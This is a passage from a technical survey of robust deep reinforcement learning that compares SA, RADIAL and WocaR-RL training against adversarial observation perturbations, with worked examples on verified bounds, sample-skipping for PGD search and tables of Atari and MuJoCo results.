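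The original theory concerns the single worst state, while the penalty sums over the states in the batch. Andam and colleagues later proved a version of the bound that averages over the states the policy visits, which is much closer to what the code does. Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the penalty for DDPG, a continuous-control algorithm that outputs a single action rather than a distribution over actions. This penalty is proportional to the distance between the actions chosen at the true and altered observations.

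### Solving the inner problem by search or by relaxation

Both penalties still contain a maximum over $B(s)$, and Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of solving it.

One method is to search for the perturbed state that makes the penalty largest. For PPO they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient ascent with random noise added at every step. The noise moves the search off the true state, where the penalty's gradient is zero. Ten steps were enough for PPO and five for DDPG. For DQN they used ordinary PGD, because the gradient of its hinge penalty isn't zero at the true state.

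The other is linear relaxation, which gives an upper bound on the penalty, and training minimises that bound. Zhang and colleagues chose the hybrid CROWN-IBP bounds, which take a few times as long as a forward pass, because earlier work had found training on plain IBP unstable and hard to reproduce. For DQN they bounded the difference between two action values directly. A low bound keeps the true penalty low, but the weights with the lowest bound need not have the lowest penalty, so their claim that with an upper bound the original objective "is guaranteed to be minimized" is too strong.

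The table gives the average reward without an attack, then under attack. For the PPO agents, the attack is the most damaging of five. For the DQN agents, it is a ten-step PGD attack with a radius of 1/255.

| Task | SA with search | SA with relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (PPO) | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d (PPO) | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
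| Pong (DQN) | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway (DQN) | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 |
| BankHeist (DQN) | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
| RoadRunner (DQN) | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 |

Every SA agent in the PPO rows beat plain PPO, which stayed below 1,000 under attack on all three robots. The search did better than the bound on all three robots, but the bound did much better on three of the four games. With DDPG, the bound did clearly better on a pole-balancing task (1,000 against 423) and on Walker2d, and the search did better on Ant and Hopper. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but input size is a plausible reason. An Atari image has 84 by 84 pixels, so a short search over thousands of coordinates may miss the true maximum. Hopper has only 11 coordinates, so there a search may come close to the maximum and a bound may mainly add slack. Some of the gaps are also small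 compared with the variation between episodes. On Humanoid, for example, the attacked scores have standard deviations above 1,000.

The bounds certified 100 per cent of the relaxation-trained agents' actions on Pong and Freeway, 98.4 per cent on BankHeist and 47.5 per cent on RoadRunner. They certified none of the PGD-trained agents' actions in any of the four games, not even on Pong, where the agent got a perfect score under attack.

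Replacing the PGD attack with a relaxation bound increased SA-DQN's training time on one GPU from about 40 hours to about 50. Plain DQN took about 15 hours.

### RADIAL and the width of the intervals

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted similar protection for less computation and built their losses on plain IBP. The RADIAL loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RADIAL}} = \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}} + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

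where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}}$ is the algorithm's ordinary loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial loss computed from bounds. Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives ordinary training. The DQN agents used $\kappa = 0.8$ and the PPO agents 0.5.

The obvious choice for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is a strict upper bound on the ordinary loss under attack. For DQN, with $y$ as the training target and $a$ as the action taken, this is

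$$\max_{q \in \{\underline Q(s,a),\,\overline Q(s,a)\}} (y - q)^2 \;+\; \sum_{b \ne a}\ \max_{q \in \{\underline Q(s,b),\,\overline Q(s,b)\}} \left(Q(s,b) - q\right)^2.$$

Each term uses the further end of its interval, so the loss falls only when the intervals get narrower. In the two-action network, suppose A's value of 1.3 already equals its target, so the ordinary loss is zero. With the IBP half-widths of 0.48 and 0.32, the adversarial loss is still $0.48^2 + 0.32^2 \approx 0.33$, although no allowed change makes the agent stop choosing A.

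This version did badly. On RoadRunner it scored 4,240 under a PGD attack at 1/255, the radius used in training, and zero at 3/255. On Freeway it scored 21.75 both with no attack and at every radius tested, while other agents scored above 30. The bounds certified all of its actions on Freeway, but the constant score suggests that the policy hardly responds to the screen, which is an easy way to make every interval narrow.

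### Penalising only the overlap

For DQN, Oikarinen and colleagues got better results by penalising only what lets an attack succeed. If the lower bound of the chosen action is above the upper bounds of all the others, the agent's choice is safe, however wide the intervals are. The loss is therefore based on the overlap between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b} D(b)\cdot\max\left(0,\ \overline Q(s,b) - \underline Q(s,a) + \tfrac12 D(b)\right)\right],\qquad D(b) = \max\left(0,\ Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\right).$$

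$D(b)$ is the difference in value between the action taken, $a$, and another action $b$. The loss weights each overlap by $D(b)$, which keeps the penalty small for two nearly equal actions because mistaking one for the other does little harm. $D(b)$ also sets the margin, as the loss reaches zero only when the guaranteed lead of $a$ over $b$ is at least half the normal lead. Training treats $D(b)$ as a constant in the weight, so the network can't lower the loss just by making all its values equal.

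In the two-action network, $D(B) = 1.3 - 0.7 = 0.6$ and the margin is 0.3. IBP gives an upper bound of 1.02 for B and a lower bound of 0.82 for A. The overlap term is $1.02 - 0.82 + 0.3 = 0.5$, and the loss is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$.

The networks in these experiments use a "dueling" design, which computes each action value as a value for the state plus an advantage for the action. The state value is the same for every action and can't change their order, so RADIAL bounds only the advantages.

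RADIAL differs from SA-DQN mainly in its relative margin, since SA-DQN uses the same floor $c$ everywhere. Oikarinen and colleagues give that floor as 1, while Zhang and colleagues call it "a small positive constant". When the true values of two actions differ by 0.1, a floor of 1 pushes the network to output a difference ten times too large, while RADIAL requires a guaranteed lead of only 0.05. In one episode of Freeway, SA-DQN overestimated its action values throughout, and RADIAL had a smaller error.

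The RoadRunner agent's score depended heavily on the size of the margin. With the default margin of 0.5 of the difference, the agent scored 44,495 without an attack. With 0.25 it scored 20,385. With 0.75 it scored 4,870, both without an attack and at every attack radius. Oikarinen and colleagues think that this requirement was too strict and that the policy collapsed into something simple. They say that 0.5 worked without tuning. BankHeist was less sensitive, at least to a smaller margin.

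Another weakness is that the loss compares the other actions with the action the agent took, which may have been chosen at random for exploration. If that action had the lowest value, every $D(b)$ is zero and the state adds nothing to the adversarial loss. A symmetric version of the loss fixes this. On BankHeist it scored slightly lower than the original without an attack but higher at 5/255 (1,305 against 1,183). On RoadRunner it scored lower at every radius.

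### Why continuous actions need another loss

The overlap loss needs a finite list of actions. With continuous actions, the sum over the other actions becomes an integral, and leaving out the single point $a$ doesn't change an integral, so the loss would penalise $a$ for overlapping with itself. Estimating the integral would also generally require random sampling. A robot policy outputs the mean and spread of a distribution instead of a number per action, so there are no separate intervals to compare.

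For PPO, RADIAL therefore goes back to a strict upper bound on the ordinary loss, and here it works much better. It replaces the current policy's probability for the action taken with a worst case:

$$\hat\pi(a_t|s_t) = \begin{cases}\underline\pi(a_t|s_t) & \text{if } A_t \ge 0,\\ \overline\pi(a_t|s_t) & \text{if } A_t < 0.\end{cases}$$

An action that turned out better than average gets the lowest probability that the bounds allow, and one that turned out worse gets the highest. This probability replaces $\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ in PPO's clipped objective. The advantage $A_t$ and the old policy's probability are unchanged, because the agent collected its experience without an attacker.

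For a normal distribution, the worst case has a closed form. IBP gives an interval for the mean action. The probability density of the action taken is lowest when the mean is at the point in that interval furthest from that action, and highest when it is at the nearest point. The one-joint robot from earlier has a mean between −0.2 and 0.3. If it took the action 0.4 and that action was good, the loss uses a mean of −0.2, which makes the action 0.67 times as likely as it really was. If the action was bad, the loss uses 0.3, which makes it 1.35 times as likely. PPO's clipping doesn't reduce either effect because it only limits changes that improve the objective.

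### How the two losses fit together

SA and RADIAL look like rival designs, but Andam and colleagues showed in 2026 that they are parts of a single bound. Write $J(\pi)$ for the policy's normal expected return and $J(\pi^{wc})$ for its return under the worst attacker. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{wc}) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^{wc}}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{TV}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{wc})\right],$$

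with both averages taken over the states that the unattacked policy visits. The first term is RADIAL's objective for PPO without the clipping, and the second is the SA penalty. RADIAL's term measures how bad the attacker's actions are in the states the agent normally reaches. But an attacked agent drifts into other states, and the SA term covers that drift. In their own tests against learned attackers, adding the SA penalty to RADIAL raised its worst score on all three robots, on Walker2d from 543 to 3,977.

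All these losses also need a weight, usually chosen by trying several and keeping the best. Andam and colleagues instead limit how much return the agent may lose under attack, for example to 20 per cent. The weight rises while the estimated loss of return is above the limit and falls when it is below. A stricter limit didn't reliably give a more robust agent. On HalfCheetah, their constrained version of RADIAL got a return of 4,680 under attack with a limit of 20 per cent and only 888 with a limit of 10 per cent.

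### RADIAL's own tests

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the DQN agents on four Atari games. They trained the agents at a radius of 1/255 and attacked every frame with ten-step PGD at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. The table gives the mean score of 20 runs at each attack radius, in that order.

| Game | Plain DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 30 / 0 / 0 | 1,237 / 1,213 / 1,130 | 1,350 / 1,348 / 1,183 |
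| Freeway | 0 / 0 / 0 | 30.0 / 30.1 / 27.7 | 33.4 / 33.4 / 29.1 |
| Pong | −21 / −21 / −21 | 21 / 21 / −20 | 21 / 21 / 21 |
| RoadRunner | 0 / 0 / 0 | 44,300 / 20,170 / 3,350 | 44,445 / 39,560 / 23,820 |

At the training radius, the two robust agents perform similarly, with RADIAL ahead by about 10 per cent on BankHeist and Freeway. The large differences on Pong and RoadRunner appear only at radii that neither agent trained on. RADIAL also took about half as long to train, even counting the ordinary training that comes first.

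The comparison is slightly uneven because RADIAL started from a DQN agent already trained for 6 million steps and added 4.5 million more, while SA-DQN trained for 6 million in total. Some of RADIAL's advantage could come from the extra steps or from starting with a good policy.

The attack is also fairly weak. Untargeted PGD only tries to change the agent's action, and the new action may be just as good. Freeway scores went up slightly under attack. An undefended agent trained with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm, scored 31,040 on RoadRunner at 1/255 and a perfect 21 on Pong at 3/255. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this robustness to the agent's max-pooling layers, which filter out small changes, and its more random training. With RADIAL training, the A3C agent scored 31,545 on RoadRunner at 5/255, more than RADIAL-DQN.

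On the robots, the attack searched for the observation that most changes the policy's action distribution, and SA-PPO trains against that change. RADIAL-PPO still scored higher on Walker2d at a radius of 0.075 (4,475 against 3,264) and slightly higher on Hopper (3,252 against 3,165). On HalfCheetah at 0.15, SA-PPO scored higher (4,173 against 4,009), and plain PPO dropped to 1,484. These scores are a poor guide to performance against stronger attackers. Against the learned attackers of Andam and colleagues, a RADIAL agent scored only 859 on Hopper at the radius used for Hopper above.

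### What an upper bound gives up

Minimising an upper bound on the loss can penalise the network at states that are safe. In the two-action network at $\epsilon = 0.08$, A is the best action everywhere in the box, yet the overlap loss is 0.30. With exact bounds it would be 0.11, so nearly two thirds of the penalty comes from the looseness of IBP. The rest comes from the margin, which requires more than an unchanged action. Either way, the gradient changes the weights at a state where no attack works, which can use up capacity the network needs to tell situations apart.

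Tighter bounds should reduce this waste, but they didn't help RADIAL much. With CROWN-IBP in place of IBP, the score at 1/255 rose slightly on Freeway, fell slightly on BankHeist and dropped from 44,445 to 34,160 on RoadRunner. As with image classifiers, the network seems to adapt until the IBP bounds are tight enough. SA-DQN was more sensitive to loose bounds. Trained on plain IBP, it still played Pong perfectly but scored zero on BankHeist even without an attack. This is probably because a loose bound is hard to reconcile with SA-DQN's fixed margin of 1, while RADIAL's margin shrinks when the actions are close in value.

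The effect of robust training on scores without an attack varies. On ProcGen, a set of games that generates new levels, Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 levels of three games. RADIAL lowered the score without an attack on those levels in every game, most of all in Jumper, from 8.69 to 6.59. On new levels, RADIAL and plain PPO scored almost the same without an attack. In Fruitbot, for example, both scored about 26.1, but under a 5/255 attack RADIAL kept 25.8 while plain PPO fell to 8.5. On Humanoid, the SA penalty raised the score without an attack from 5,271 to 6,401 with relaxation and 6,624 with search. Zhang and colleagues trained each of these agents at least 15 times and saw the improvement consistently.

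## Which samples can be left out of the inner maximisation

SA and RADIAL put a verified bound in the loss, but training can also use a bound to choose which states to attack. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD runs all ten steps on every state, including those where no allowed perturbation could change the agent's action. If a bound that takes little compute can be used to identify those states first, training can leave them out of the inner maximisation.

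### The exclusion test

Write $a^*$ for the agent's greedy action at the true state $s$. Training can skip the search at $s$ if

$$\underline{Q}(s,a^*) \;>\; \max_{b \ne a^*} \overline{Q}(s,b).$$

A state that passes is certified, meaning the agent picks $a^*$ for every observation in $B(s)$ that the attacker could report, so no attack within $B(s)$ can change the greedy action.

The table shows the test on the two-action network at three radii. It lists A's guaranteed lead, which is A's lower bound minus B's upper bound. If the lead is positive, the sample can be left out.

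| Radius | Lead from IBP | Lead from linear relaxation | Search needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | No |
| 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.12 | Only if the bound is IBP |
| 0.12 | −0.60 | −0.12 | Yes |

At a perturbation radius of 0.12, the attacker can report $(0.38, 0.32)$, where B is worth 0.94 and A only 0.82, so a search would find a successful attack. Linear relaxation excludes this sample at radii up to the true limit of 0.10, but in a larger network with unstable ReLUs it would usually do so only up to a smaller radius.

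A sample left out of the inner maximisation should stay in the ordinary loss, because passing the test means only that an attacker can't change the action, which may still be bad. Early in training, a network can score a terrible action far above the others.

### A loose bound wastes searches but skips no unsafe state

Whether a bound can safely be used to leave out a sample depends on soundness. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defines a certification method as sound if every input it certifies is robust. The exclusion test is sound because the bounds hold everywhere in the box. It isn't complete, so some safe states fail it. At a radius of 0.08, IBP fails to certify the example state, so PGD runs its ten steps and finds no change of action, and the only loss is the computation for those steps.

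A failed attack doesn't prove that a state is safe to skip. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) trains a DQN agent through a series of growing radii and jumps ahead when attacks show that the agent already withstands the next ones. It skips whole training stages, not single states. In its Pong experiments, repeated RADIAL training at growing radii left the network's gradients almost zero nearly everywhere, so PGD had no direction to follow. For networks like this, the strongest attack was often a one-step search from 1,000 random starting points. A rule that skipped every state where PGD had failed would therefore have skipped vulnerable ones too. Verified bounds avoid this problem because they don't depend on the gradient with respect to the input.

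### How long a verdict lasts

A verification result holds only for the weights it was computed with. Suppose an update raises the constant in $Q_B$ from 0.3 to 0.45. A still has the higher value at the true state, by 0.45, but at a radius of 0.08 the attacker's best perturbed observation now gives 1.01 for B and 0.98 for A, so an attack succeeds on a state that linear relaxation certified before the update.

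This is a practical problem for DQN, which reuses stored steps many times, because storing the verification result with each step would avoid repeating the check. Wu and Vorobeychik do something similar with attacks, computing each perturbation once and storing it in the replay buffer. They cut the buffer from RADIAL's 200,000 steps to 50,000 to keep the stored perturbations fresh. A stale perturbation is still an allowed observation, so at worst it is a weak attack, but a stale verification result can cause training to skip a vulnerable state. Recomputing the bounds at every update avoids this.

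An old certificate may also be out of date because most methods raise the radius during training, and a certificate at one radius covers only that radius and smaller ones.

### Losses that the test does not cover

An attack can raise the training loss without changing the greedy action. Suppose a softmax turns the two-action network's values into probabilities, and training uses Wang's cross-entropy loss. At the true state, A has a probability of 0.65 and the loss is 0.44. With a radius of 0.05, the worst allowed report lowers the probability to 0.57 and raises the loss to 0.55. Both bounds exclude the sample, but PGD would have found a higher loss and a different gradient, so skipping the search changes what the network learns.

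An agent that samples its actions from these probabilities picks B 43 per cent of the time under attack, instead of 35. Oikarinen and colleagues trained their A3C and PPO agents with sampled actions but evaluated them with the most likely action, so the exclusion test would apply to those discrete-action agents during evaluation but not during training.

Value regression has a similar gap. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, train a network called CAR-DQN with the loss

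$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \left|\, y - Q_\theta(\hat s, a) \,\right|,$$

where $y$ is the ordinary DQN target for the true state. The network has to output the right value at every altered observation, whether or not the action changes. In the two-action network at a radius of 0.05, $Q_A$ can lie anywhere from 1.1 to 1.5, so with a target of 1.3 the worst error is 0.2.

Excluding such a sample needs a tolerance $\tau$. Training can skip the search if

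$$\max\left(y - \underline Q(s,a),\ \overline Q(s,a) - y\right) \le \tau.$$

Linear relaxation gives 0.2 for the left-hand side and IBP gives 0.3, so a tolerance of 0.25 excludes the sample only with linear relaxation. Li and colleagues penalise value errors even when they don't change the action, because they prove that in some environments a network can be arbitrarily close to the optimal action values on average and still have a successful attack near almost every state. Limiting the largest error prevents this.

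Continuous policies always need a tolerance, since any shift in the mean action changes the distribution. For the one-joint robot in the previous section, the bound on the penalty was 0.18. With a tolerance of 0.02, training would skip only states where the mean can move by at most 0.1, which limits total variation to 0.1. The bound on lost return from the first section is useful only when total variation stays below 0.01. Guaranteeing that would take a tolerance of 0.0002, which allows the mean to shift by at most 0.01, and few states are likely to qualify. In practice the tolerance would be a setting to tune and would not give a useful guarantee on the agent's return.

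### Published losses that already exclude states

The SA penalty for DQN is constant once the Q-value of $a^*$ exceeds that of every other action by a margin of at least $c$ everywhere in the box. If a bound guarantees that margin, skipping the search gives exactly the same update as running it. RADIAL's overlap loss is likewise zero when the guaranteed margin is at least half the margin at the unperturbed state. The table shows the largest radius at which the example state can be left out of each loss.

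| Guaranteed lead required | Limit with IBP | Limit with linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| None (the plain test) | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 (SA with $c = 0.1$) | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 (RADIAL) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1 (SA with $c = 1$) | Never | Never |

With $c = 1$ the state can never drop out, because A's normal lead is only 0.6.

Leaving out samples saves little computation in either method. SA with PGD has to run the whole search before we know that the penalty is at its minimum. RADIAL has no search to skip, so it could save only the backward pass at states where the loss is zero.

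RADIAL's loss can also be zero at an unsafe state if the stored action was exploratory. In the two-action network, a stored step that took B has zero loss at every radius, including 0.12, where an attack works. An explicit rule should therefore compare the bounds with the greedy action rather than the stored one.

Unlike both losses, the plain test has no margin, so states could spend much of training close to failing it. Suppose a state passes with a lead of 0.001. The robust loss then ignores it, and ordinary updates, which keep moving the action values towards new targets, may erode the lead until the test fails. The search resumes until the lead is slightly above zero, then stops again. Oikarinen and colleagues tried RADIAL without a margin, and the agents didn't reach the robustness they wanted, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The obvious remedy is to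 skip a search only when the guaranteed lead exceeds some margin, although this excludes fewer states.

### Weighting states by what a changed action costs

RADIAL weights each overlap by the difference in value, because some changes of action hardly matter. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) instead weights whole states, giving more weight to those where a bad action would be catastrophic. As Andam and colleagues formulate it, the weight is the state's normal value minus the lowest value that any action has under the worst attack.

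The exclusion test can use the same idea. If every action that the bounds can't rule out is nearly as good as $a^*$, training can skip the search even though the action might change. At a radius of 0.12, the bounds can't rule out B, whose value is 0.6 lower than that of $a^*$, so training runs the search. If the constant in $Q_B$ were 0.85, the gap would be only 0.05 and the search would hardly be worth running. This guarantee is weaker because it assumes that the network's values are right.

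Wu and Vorobeychik object to judging states one at a time. Work on classifiers sets each input's difficulty by whether an attack on it succeeds, which they call "not meaningful in DRL", where success is measured by the whole policy's reward. The objection is fair for any method that ranks states by how easily their action changes, since a changed action may be harmless. It applies less to the plain exclusion test, which removes only states where the action can't change.

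Li and colleagues measured how concentrating training on a few samples affects scores under a PGD attack. CAR-DQN weights each sample in a batch of 32 by its worst-case error, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the weighting favours samples with larger errors. Training uses only the worst sample at $\lambda = 0$ and weights all samples equally at $\lambda = \infty$. The table gives the scores.

| Game | Only the worst sample | Weighted, $\lambda = 1$ | All samples equal |
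|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.7 |
| Freeway | 31.5 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| BankHeist | 1,289 | 1,357 | 1,316 |
| RoadRunner | 24,540 | 48,230 | 36,760 |

In three games, training on one sample in 32 did about as well as training on all of them equally. In RoadRunner it did much worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to poor use of the data. Their weighting removes more than the exclusion test does, because a single loss covers both value learning and robust training, so a dropped sample is lost to both. It also saves no bound computations, because finding the worst sample requires bounding all 32.

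### Explicit skipping in image classifiers

Nobody seems to have published a deep reinforcement learning method that skips PGD at states a verified bound has certified. The skipping rule here is derived from the published losses, and its effect on an agent's robustness is untested. Some image classification methods explicitly skip samples, but the known ones choose them by rules of thumb instead of verified bounds.

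In *BulletTrain*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divide training images into three groups: outliers, which the network gets wrong even without an attack; boundary examples, which it gets right only without an attack; and robust examples, which it gets right even under attack. They first tested the idea on handwritten digits, using a ten-step attack to sort the images. Seven-step PGD on every image gave a robust accuracy of 90.6 per cent. Skipping PGD on the outliers did not lower it, but skipping PGD on the boundary examples kept it below 40 per cent. Skipping PGD on the robust examples gave at most 89.2 per cent, a drop of at least 1.4 points, even though the ten-step attack had failed on those images.

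Running an attack on every image to decide which ones to leave out saves no computation. The method instead uses the spread of the network's output probabilities to estimate which images can be skipped, because images that the network classifies confidently are usually far from the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, it was combined with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises any shift in the output probabilities.

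| Search steps on examples judged robust | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (ordinary TRADES, all images) | 84.92% | 56.61% | 1× |
| 2 | 85.89% | 56.35% | 2.2× |
| 0 | 87.50% | 52.10% | 2.7× |

Skipping the inner maximisation completely on excluded images lowered robust accuracy by 4.5 points, and running just two steps recovered nearly all of it. Part of the drop may come from images that the rule wrongly judged robust. TRADES also keeps a useful gradient on images whose label can't change, as cross-entropy does in the two-action network. A short search on excluded states might therefore be a sensible compromise for agents trained with a smoothness loss, but it would be unnecessary for the SA hinge.

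Outliers made up 18 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, but the savings from leaving them out don't carry over to reinforcement learning, because without labels there are no outliers.

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, run PGD on a quarter of each batch, favouring images where the correct class scores only slightly above the next-highest class. For the first two epochs they choose images at random, because the leads aren't yet reliable. On CIFAR-10 this gave 40.25 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 38.02 per cent for PGD on every image and 30.23 per cent for a random quarter, so the choice of samples matters. But a large lead at the unaltered input doesn't certify the sample, because the lead can disappear within the perturbation box if the network's outputs change steeply enough.

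*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) also shortens the search, by ending PGD as soon as the network misclassifies the image. This saves steps only on vulnerable samples, so it would complement the exclusion test. But if the loss measures how far the rival action leads, stopping when the action first changes gives a weaker attack.

Certificates can also speed up the search itself. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and Montague, 2023) uses them to attack classifiers, and its attack found the smallest successful change 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks. An agent's bounds could similarly help at states that fail the test, by ruling out actions that the attacker can never trigger. If only two of an Atari game's 18 actions remain possible, a search aimed at particular actions needs to try only one alternative to the agent's original choice.

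### When the check pays for itself

Suppose a search takes $K$ steps of cost $g$ each, the bound costs $b$, and the test excludes a share $p$ of the samples. Searching everywhere costs $Kg$ per sample. Checking first costs $b + (1-p)Kg$. The check pays when

$$p > \frac{b}{K g}.$$

IBP takes about two forward passes, and a search step takes one forward and one backward pass, so $b$ is roughly equal to $g$. With ten search steps, the check saves time once it excludes more than 10 per cent of samples. If it excludes 70 per cent, the average time per sample falls from $10g$ to about $g + 0.3 \times 10g = 4g$. If the search takes half of all training time, that total falls by about 30 per cent.

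| Search steps | Break-even share, $b = g$ | Break-even share, $b = 3g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 7 | 14% | 43% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 6% |

With a one-step search, the check would save no computation overall even if it excluded every sample, so it isn't worth using in Wu and Vorobeychik's method, which takes only one step. Full linear relaxation can take as much computation as thousands of forward passes, so it never saves computation with searches of this length.

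When the search is faster, the check must exclude a larger share of samples to break even. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett et al., 2025) shows that PGD can stop when it starts to cycle without changing the measured robustness. The method is meant for evaluations with thousands of steps, so a ten-step training search would probably gain less. If early stopping cut the average search from ten steps to four, the check would need to exclude 25 per cent of samples to break even.

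Measured savings tend to be smaller than such calculations predict. Ye and colleagues skipped the search on three quarters of the images, but training time on CIFAR-10 fell by only 22 per cent, from 255.6 to 198.5 minutes, although they describe this as nearly a twofold reduction. Hua and colleagues came closer to their prediction, measuring a speed-up of 2.7 against the 3.0 expected from their step count. A graphics processor handles a full batch efficiently, so searching on 38 samples instead of 128 may take more than 30 per cent of the time.

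Li and colleagues argue that $p$ could be close to 1, because a small change to an observation rarely changes which action is truly best. They treat the exceptions as almost an empty set. That seems optimistic for states that vary smoothly, such as a robot's joint angles, because two actions must tie where the best action changes, and states close to the tie are vulnerable. Atari frames may be isolated enough from one another for the claim to hold.

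The number of samples the test can exclude depends on the network's bounds, and the measurements are discouraging. Zhang and colleagues could certify no actions of their PGD-trained agents. Li and colleagues could certify none either, except for 25 per cent with SA-DQN on Freeway. CAR-DQN trained with PGD still scored 43,286 on RoadRunner under attack, so its actions were mostly hard to change even though none could be certified. For such an agent, the test would exclude no samples and add 10 per cent to the computation of a ten-step search. About 90 to 100 per cent of actions could be certified for the agents trained with bounds on Pong and BankHeist, but their training uses no search that could be skipped.

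These figures are for finished agents at the full radius. The share would be higher early in the radius schedule, when the box is tiny and the bounds are tight. If the radius rose steadily from zero to 0.08 and the weights stayed the same, IBP would exclude the example state for the first three quarters of the rise but not after that.

The training loss would probably have to include the bound to keep $p$ high at the full radius. Some classifier methods already average an IBP loss and a PGD loss. Training an agent that way would require the bounds anyway, so the check would need no extra computation and each excluded state would save a search. With ten search steps and 70 per cent of states excluded, the bound and the search together would take 4 units of computation instead of 11.

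## Bounding the damage over the long run

SA and RADIAL limit how far an attack can move the agent's action at one state. They do not measure what happens afterwards, though the same small change in action can be harmless in one state and ruinous in another. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that walks home past a bomb. Two policies both get home safely when there is no attack, but one keeps well away from the bomb and the other passes right beside it, where a slight turn would destroy the agent. The two policies may score equally well under a smoothness penalty.

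Suppose reaching home gives a reward of 10, hitting the bomb gives −10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The short route takes two steps and passes the bomb after the first, while a detour takes four steps. Without an attack, the short route is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the detour $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, so an ordinary agent takes the short route. If an attacker can turn the agent onto the bomb, the short route is worth −9 and the detour is still worth 7.29. The agent has to choose the detour at the fork, before any danger is nearby. Liang and colleagues' method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), trains the agent to do this without training an attacker.

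### The worst-attack operator

Zhang and colleagues' equation for the worst-attack value, given in the first section, takes its minimum over altered observations outside the average over next states. To find that minimum, the attacker must know where each action leads, and a learning agent doesn't have those probabilities. Alternating training gets around this by letting a second agent learn the attack from extra experience. WocaR-RL instead works with action values, which puts the minimum inside the average:

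$$(\underline{\mathcal T}^\pi Q)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')} Q(s',a')\right],\qquad \mathcal A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s') = \{\pi(\hat s') : \hat s' \in B(s')\}.$$

$\mathcal A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ is the reachable action set. An altered observation matters only through the action it causes, so the attacker's choice among thousands of possible images becomes a choice among a few actions. One stored step $(s,a,r,s')$ is then enough to form a training target, as in ordinary Q-learning, except that the target uses a minimum over the reachable actions instead of a maximum over all actions.

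The definition assumes that the trained agent always takes its greedy or mean action. An agent that sampled from a normal distribution could take any action, so its reachable set would be the whole action space.

The operator is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two value functions $F$ and $G$ brings them closer together:

$$\max_{s,a}\left|(\underline{\mathcal T}^\pi F)(s,a) - (\underline{\mathcal T}^\pi G)(s,a)\right| \;\le\; \gamma\,\max_{s,a}\left|F(s,a) - G(s,a)\right|.$$

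When the update is applied to two value functions, the rewards cancel in the difference between the results. Two minima over the same set can't differ by more than the largest difference between the two functions on that set, and averaging over next states can't increase that difference. Discounting then shrinks it, so repeated application converges to the same values from any starting guess. Liang and colleagues show that these values are the worst-attack action values, the return from taking $a$ in $s$ if the strongest allowed attacker acts at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 230 applications reduce the initial error to a tenth.

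### Why a set that is too large gives a lower bound

Computing the exact reachable set is hard, so WocaR-RL uses verified bounds to find a larger set that contains it. With discrete actions, this set is the list of actions that Greedy Worst-Case Reward uses. With continuous actions, it is the box between the lower and upper bounds on the mean action.

The minimum over a larger set is never higher than the minimum over a smaller one, so applying the operator with the larger set to the true worst-attack values can't raise any of them. Lower inputs never give higher outputs, so further applications can't raise the values, and they settle at or below the true ones. A loose bound can therefore make a policy look more fragile than it is, but it can't make the policy look safer.

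In an example backup, the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the worst-attack values in the next state are 10 for action A and 4 for action B. If only A is reachable, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. If both are reachable, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. If the two-action network from the earlier sections chooses the action in that next state, and the true state is $(0.5, 0.2)$, the target depends on the radius and the type of bound.

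| Radius | Target with IBP | Target with linear relaxation | Exact target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.08 | 4.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.12 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

At a radius of 0.08, IBP can't rule out B, so the target is 5.4 too low. This error carries back to earlier states, shrinking by a tenth at each step. At a certified state, the set contains only the greedy action, so the backup is the same as in ordinary policy evaluation.

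### A second critic and a more cautious policy

WocaR-RL trains an extra network, the worst-attack critic $\underline Q_\phi$, to match these targets:

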